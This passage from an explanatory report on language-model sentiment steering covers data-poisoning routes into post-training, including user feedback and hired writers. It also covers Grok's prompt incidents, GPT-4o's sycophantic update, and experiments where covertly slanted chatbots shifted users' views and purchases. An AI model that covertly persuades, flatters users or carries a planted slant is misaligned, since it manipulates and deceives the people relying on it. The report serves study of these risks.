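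Users also could not rely on Grok's own explanation. When one asked why it kept returning to the subject, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. This was partly right, because the prompt did contain an instruction, but xAI denied having authorized it. A model may be able to repeat what is in its prompt, but it has no comparable record of its training data to consult, so a poisoned model could not explain its behavior even this well.

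A system prompt and pre-training text may also combine to produce harmful output. In July 2025 Grok began producing antisemitic text, and xAI removed a directive from its system prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University. Hall pointed to the unfiltered online text that such models are first trained on, and said the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content.

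A developer could separate the causes by removing them one at a time:

1. Ask the same questions without the system prompt and without retrieved pages. If the slant disappears, the weights alone don't produce it.
2. If it remains, ask the same questions of the versions saved before and after each stage of training. This shows when the slant appeared.
3. Retrain from the version before that stage, leaving out one source of data at a time. If the slant disappears with one source, that source contributed to it.

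An outsider can seldom get past the first step, and even that requires the company to offer access to the model without its usual prompt. Even the third step doesn't prove an attack, because an annotator with strong opinions could submit the same examples as one bribed to slant the data. The investigator would also need evidence about who supplied the data and why.

### How outside data enters post-training

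Public datasets are the most visible route for poisoned data to enter post-training. Fendley and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 of them. A developer who downloads one usually knows little about who wrote its examples.

Other data come from people the developer pays. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company fine-tunes its models on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". A hired writer could slant some of those responses. The Phantom Transfer experiments suggest that an existing model could do so too, although OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses other companies' models.

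The most widely available way to poison post-training data is through user feedback, which anyone with an account can submit. Hillel and colleagues write that providers often collect feedback from ordinary users as well as paid annotators and periodically update their models with it. In a laboratory attack, they used user feedback to plant false claims in a model.

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o suggests that user ratings can help change a deployed model's tone without an attacker. The update, fully released on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

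One of the changes in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. In a simplified version with two signals, the total reward for an answer is

r_primary + w · r_users,

where w is the weight on user ratings. Suppose the primary signal puts a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. The frank answer then leads by 1 − 1.5w. With w = 0.5 it still wins by 0.25, but with w = 0.8 it loses by 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, but the example matches the company's explanation. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified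 the shift.

The GPT-4o update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said each change may have played a part, and it did not report a test of the ratings alone. The model also shifted toward agreeing with its users, which many users reward without coordinating. An attacker who wanted ChatGPT to criticize one company would have to outweigh honest ratings of answers about that company. That might take few accounts if hardly anyone asks about it, but the GPT-4o episode doesn't show how many.

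OpenAI's checks before release are more directly relevant to sentiment steering. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The problem became clear after about two days of wider use. Unlike the flattery, which any ChatGPT user could run into, a slant against one company would appear only to people who asked about that company.

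### Experiments on people who used slanted models

If someone steered a deployed model, the damage would depend on whether its answers changed what users think or do. Researchers have tested this by deliberately slanting models and measuring the effect on volunteers.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people in the United States each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided, and the other two had a writing assistant based on GPT-3. Hidden prompts directed the assistant to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

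People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue in its favour, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Opinions also moved in a survey afterwards, which suggests that people weren't just accepting suggestions to save effort. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The shifts were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which are small by the usual conventions. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, merely having an assistant can't explain the result.

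Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied conversation instead of autocomplete. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, again created with hidden instructions. Each participant did two tasks, in random order. In one, they discussed two obscure political topics with the model, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage.

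The conservative model had the most consistent effect. For members of both parties, the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion on topics that liberals usually support were about four times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one. The liberal model lowered both parties' support for topics that conservatives usually support, but it had no detectable effect on the liberal topics, perhaps because the neutral model had already moved people in a liberal direction.

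In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services, and could revise their plan after talking with the model. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 9.0) and raised spending on veterans by 5.5 (3.0 to 8.0). Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points (3.9 to 9.3) and raised education by 5.0 (2.6 to 7.4). All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

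Fisher and colleagues found that about 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognized that it was biased. They found no sign that recognizing the bias protected people, but they caution that the study may have been too small to detect such protection.

### The strongest recent evidence

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured a real choice instead of a stated opinion. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a Kindle title to receive. The researchers secretly labelled a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot powered by one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers registered their predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results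 later.

The last column of the table measures detection as the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias were scored as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
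| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The headline comparison, 61.2% against 22.4%, reflects both the move from search to chat and the persuasion. For sentiment steering, the covert and neutral chatbots make a better comparison because they differ mainly in what the model said about the books. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 13.8 percentage points higher with the covert chatbot, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. The covert persuasion therefore led about one participant in seven to choose a sponsored book.

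Covert persuasion was less effective than open persuasion but harder to notice. An attacker who poisons training data must similarly choose between a strong slant and a hidden one.

Participants mostly kept the book they had chosen when offered a dollar instead, at similar rates in every group. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

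Writing assistants built on newer models still shift users' attitudes. Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the second experiment, which used GPT-4. Scientific American adds that the shift appeared even among people who used none of the suggested text.

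### Whether a warning helps

The "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' study did not significantly reduce the effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a more pointed warning, which worked better. The published version describes a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most economists reject. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then argued against the participants' beliefs over three rounds of conversation.

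Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning. This suggests that people discount a model they believe to be politically hostile. But the model's arguments supported the economists' consensus, so the warning made people less likely to accept well-supported claims. A warning would also be of little use against a poisoned model that nobody suspects.

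### From slanted prompts to poisoned data

Jakesch, Fisher, Salvi and their colleagues slanted their models with instructions in the prompt. Their results measure the harm a slanted model could do, not how well poisoned data would produce one. Jakesch and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, but the resulting models did not argue consistently for the intended side.

Jakesch and colleagues' prompts probably produced a slant more often than many poisoned models would. Their assistants supported the intended side in 86% of the complete sentences they suggested, while Yan and colleagues' poisoned Alpaca criticized Biden in 44.5% of its answers.

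On the other hand, the volunteers used a slanted model for a single session, while people may consult a deployed one for months. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate. The potential audience is large, since about half of American adults use chatbots and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). But a model steered against one politician would affect only people who ask about that politician or a closely related subject, and no study has estimated how many people do.
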